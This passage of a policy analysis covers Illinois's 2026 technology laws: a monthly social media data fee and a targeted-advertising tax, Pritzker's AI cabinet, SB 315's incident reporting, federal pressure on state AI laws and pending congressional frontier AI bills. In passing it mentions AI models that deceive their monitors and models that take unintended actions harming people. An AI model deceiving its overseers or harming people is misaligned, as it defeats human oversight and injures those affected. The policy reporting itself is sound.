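Illinois also found a way to charge social media companies. SB 3019, the tax bill that Pritzker signed on June 16, imposes a monthly fee from January 1, 2027, on platforms that collect data from more than 100,000 Illinois users. The rate rises with the number of users, as the *Illinois End of Session Report* explains:

| Illinois users | Monthly fee |
|---|---|
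| 100,000 to 500,000 | $0.10 per user |
| 500,000 to 1 million | $40,000, plus $0.25 per user |
| Over 1 million | $165,000, plus $0.50 per user above 1 million |

The fixed amounts suggest that each rate applies only to the users within its own bracket. On that reading, a platform with 5 million Illinois users would pay $165,000 plus $2 million a month, or about $26 million a year. The state expects to raise about $200 million a year, which will go to schools. Platforms may not charge Illinois users more to recover the money.

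The same bill puts a 10% tax, also starting January 1, on companies' receipts from targeted advertising in Illinois if those receipts exceed $1 million a year. News organizations are exempt. Revenue estimates range from zero to $800 million because a court might strike the tax down. Maryland has been defending a similar tax since 2021, partly against the claim that it violates a federal ban on taxes that discriminate against online commerce. As a precaution, Illinois lawmakers did not count on any of this money in the budget.

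Although neither charge regulates AI directly, they may matter more than SB 315 to a company judging how expensive it is to do business in Illinois. A large platform will owe the fee every month even if it breaks no rules, and its annual total could be many times the largest fine for a first violation of SB 315.

### Pritzker's AI cabinet and his requests to Congress

In September, Pritzker set up a group within state government to explore more regulation of AI, according to CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*.

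Such a group can recommend a rule for companion chatbots, but it cannot make up for the House's inaction, because only the legislature can impose new duties like those in SB 316 on private companies. It could be more useful in carrying out existing Illinois laws. For example, it could help finish the rules on AI in employment, which the Department of Human Rights withdrew so it could work further with other agencies.

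Under SB 315, the state's emergency agency must also prepare before the new year for developers' filings and incident reports. It has long experience with floods and tornadoes but little with AI models that deceive their monitors. The 72-hour deadline will not help much if the agency cannot tell serious reports from trivial ones.

In November, Pritzker published a 200-point agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, calling for a federal framework on privacy, AI safety and data centers, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Illinois had passed a major law on only one of those subjects, AI safety.

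The request fits Pritzker's complaint about Congress when he signed SB 315 in July. Dougherty described that signing as part of a push by states to build a national framework without Washington. A federal law could strengthen or replace this framework, so Pritzker and the AI companies can both ask for one while wanting very different versions. Illinois could keep its outside audits if Congress set a minimum standard, but the audits might disappear if Congress set the only standard, as many companies would prefer.

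### Washington and the state laws

President Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money. In mid-June, after the legislature passed SB 315 but before Pritzker signed it, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois was among the states increasingly regulating AI despite the threat.

There is no clear evidence that the administration has since punished Illinois. A Justice Department lawsuit would be public, but a federal agency can delay a grant, or add a condition to the next one, without announcing that an AI law was the reason. In 2023 the federal government allotted Illinois just over $1 billion for broadband, though the order puts only part of that money at risk.

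The administration may also have little reason to sue Illinois soon, because none of SB 315's duties has begun. If the Justice Department argued that the act unlawfully compels companies to speak, the same argument would apply to California's law, which is already in force. A ruling against California would weaken the Illinois act without a separate suit.

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

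By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably leave the most room for SB 315. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, a power Illinois agencies don't have. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which is much tougher than Illinois's approach.

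A clause that preserves "stronger" state laws can still cause disputes. A developer could argue that the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators are a stronger check than the Illinois audit and make it unnecessary, and the state could reply that the two check different things. SB 315's clause on federal standards would help the developer only if the federal law also required comparable independent audits.

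Like the bills in Springfield, the federal bills have a deadline. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must be reintroduced. Even with a Democratic Congress, supporters would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, eight months after Illinois's audit requirement.

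### Have the warnings of April come true?

The threat of federal retaliation has not visibly changed what Illinois does. Pritzker signed SB 315 and then asked for more regulation. A legislator worried about broadband money could still have let a bill die in committee without saying why, though there is no evidence that this happened to any of the six.

The warning that companies would leave Illinois is also unconfirmed, with no clear evidence that an AI developer has left or withdrawn a model because of the 2026 laws. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, so neither is likely to leave over it.

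But companies have not yet had to comply with most of the new rules, so the fact that they have stayed is little evidence of the cost. A company could also prove TechNet right without closing an office, by releasing a feature everywhere except Illinois or delaying it there for a few months. Most residents would never notice. HB 5511 might have this effect on social media apps in 2028, when developers have to build a separate version for minors.

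The law's first real test comes on January 1, 2027, when the yearly filing requirement for large developers begins. Filing costs little, so a company that refused would probably be objecting to the law itself rather than the expense.
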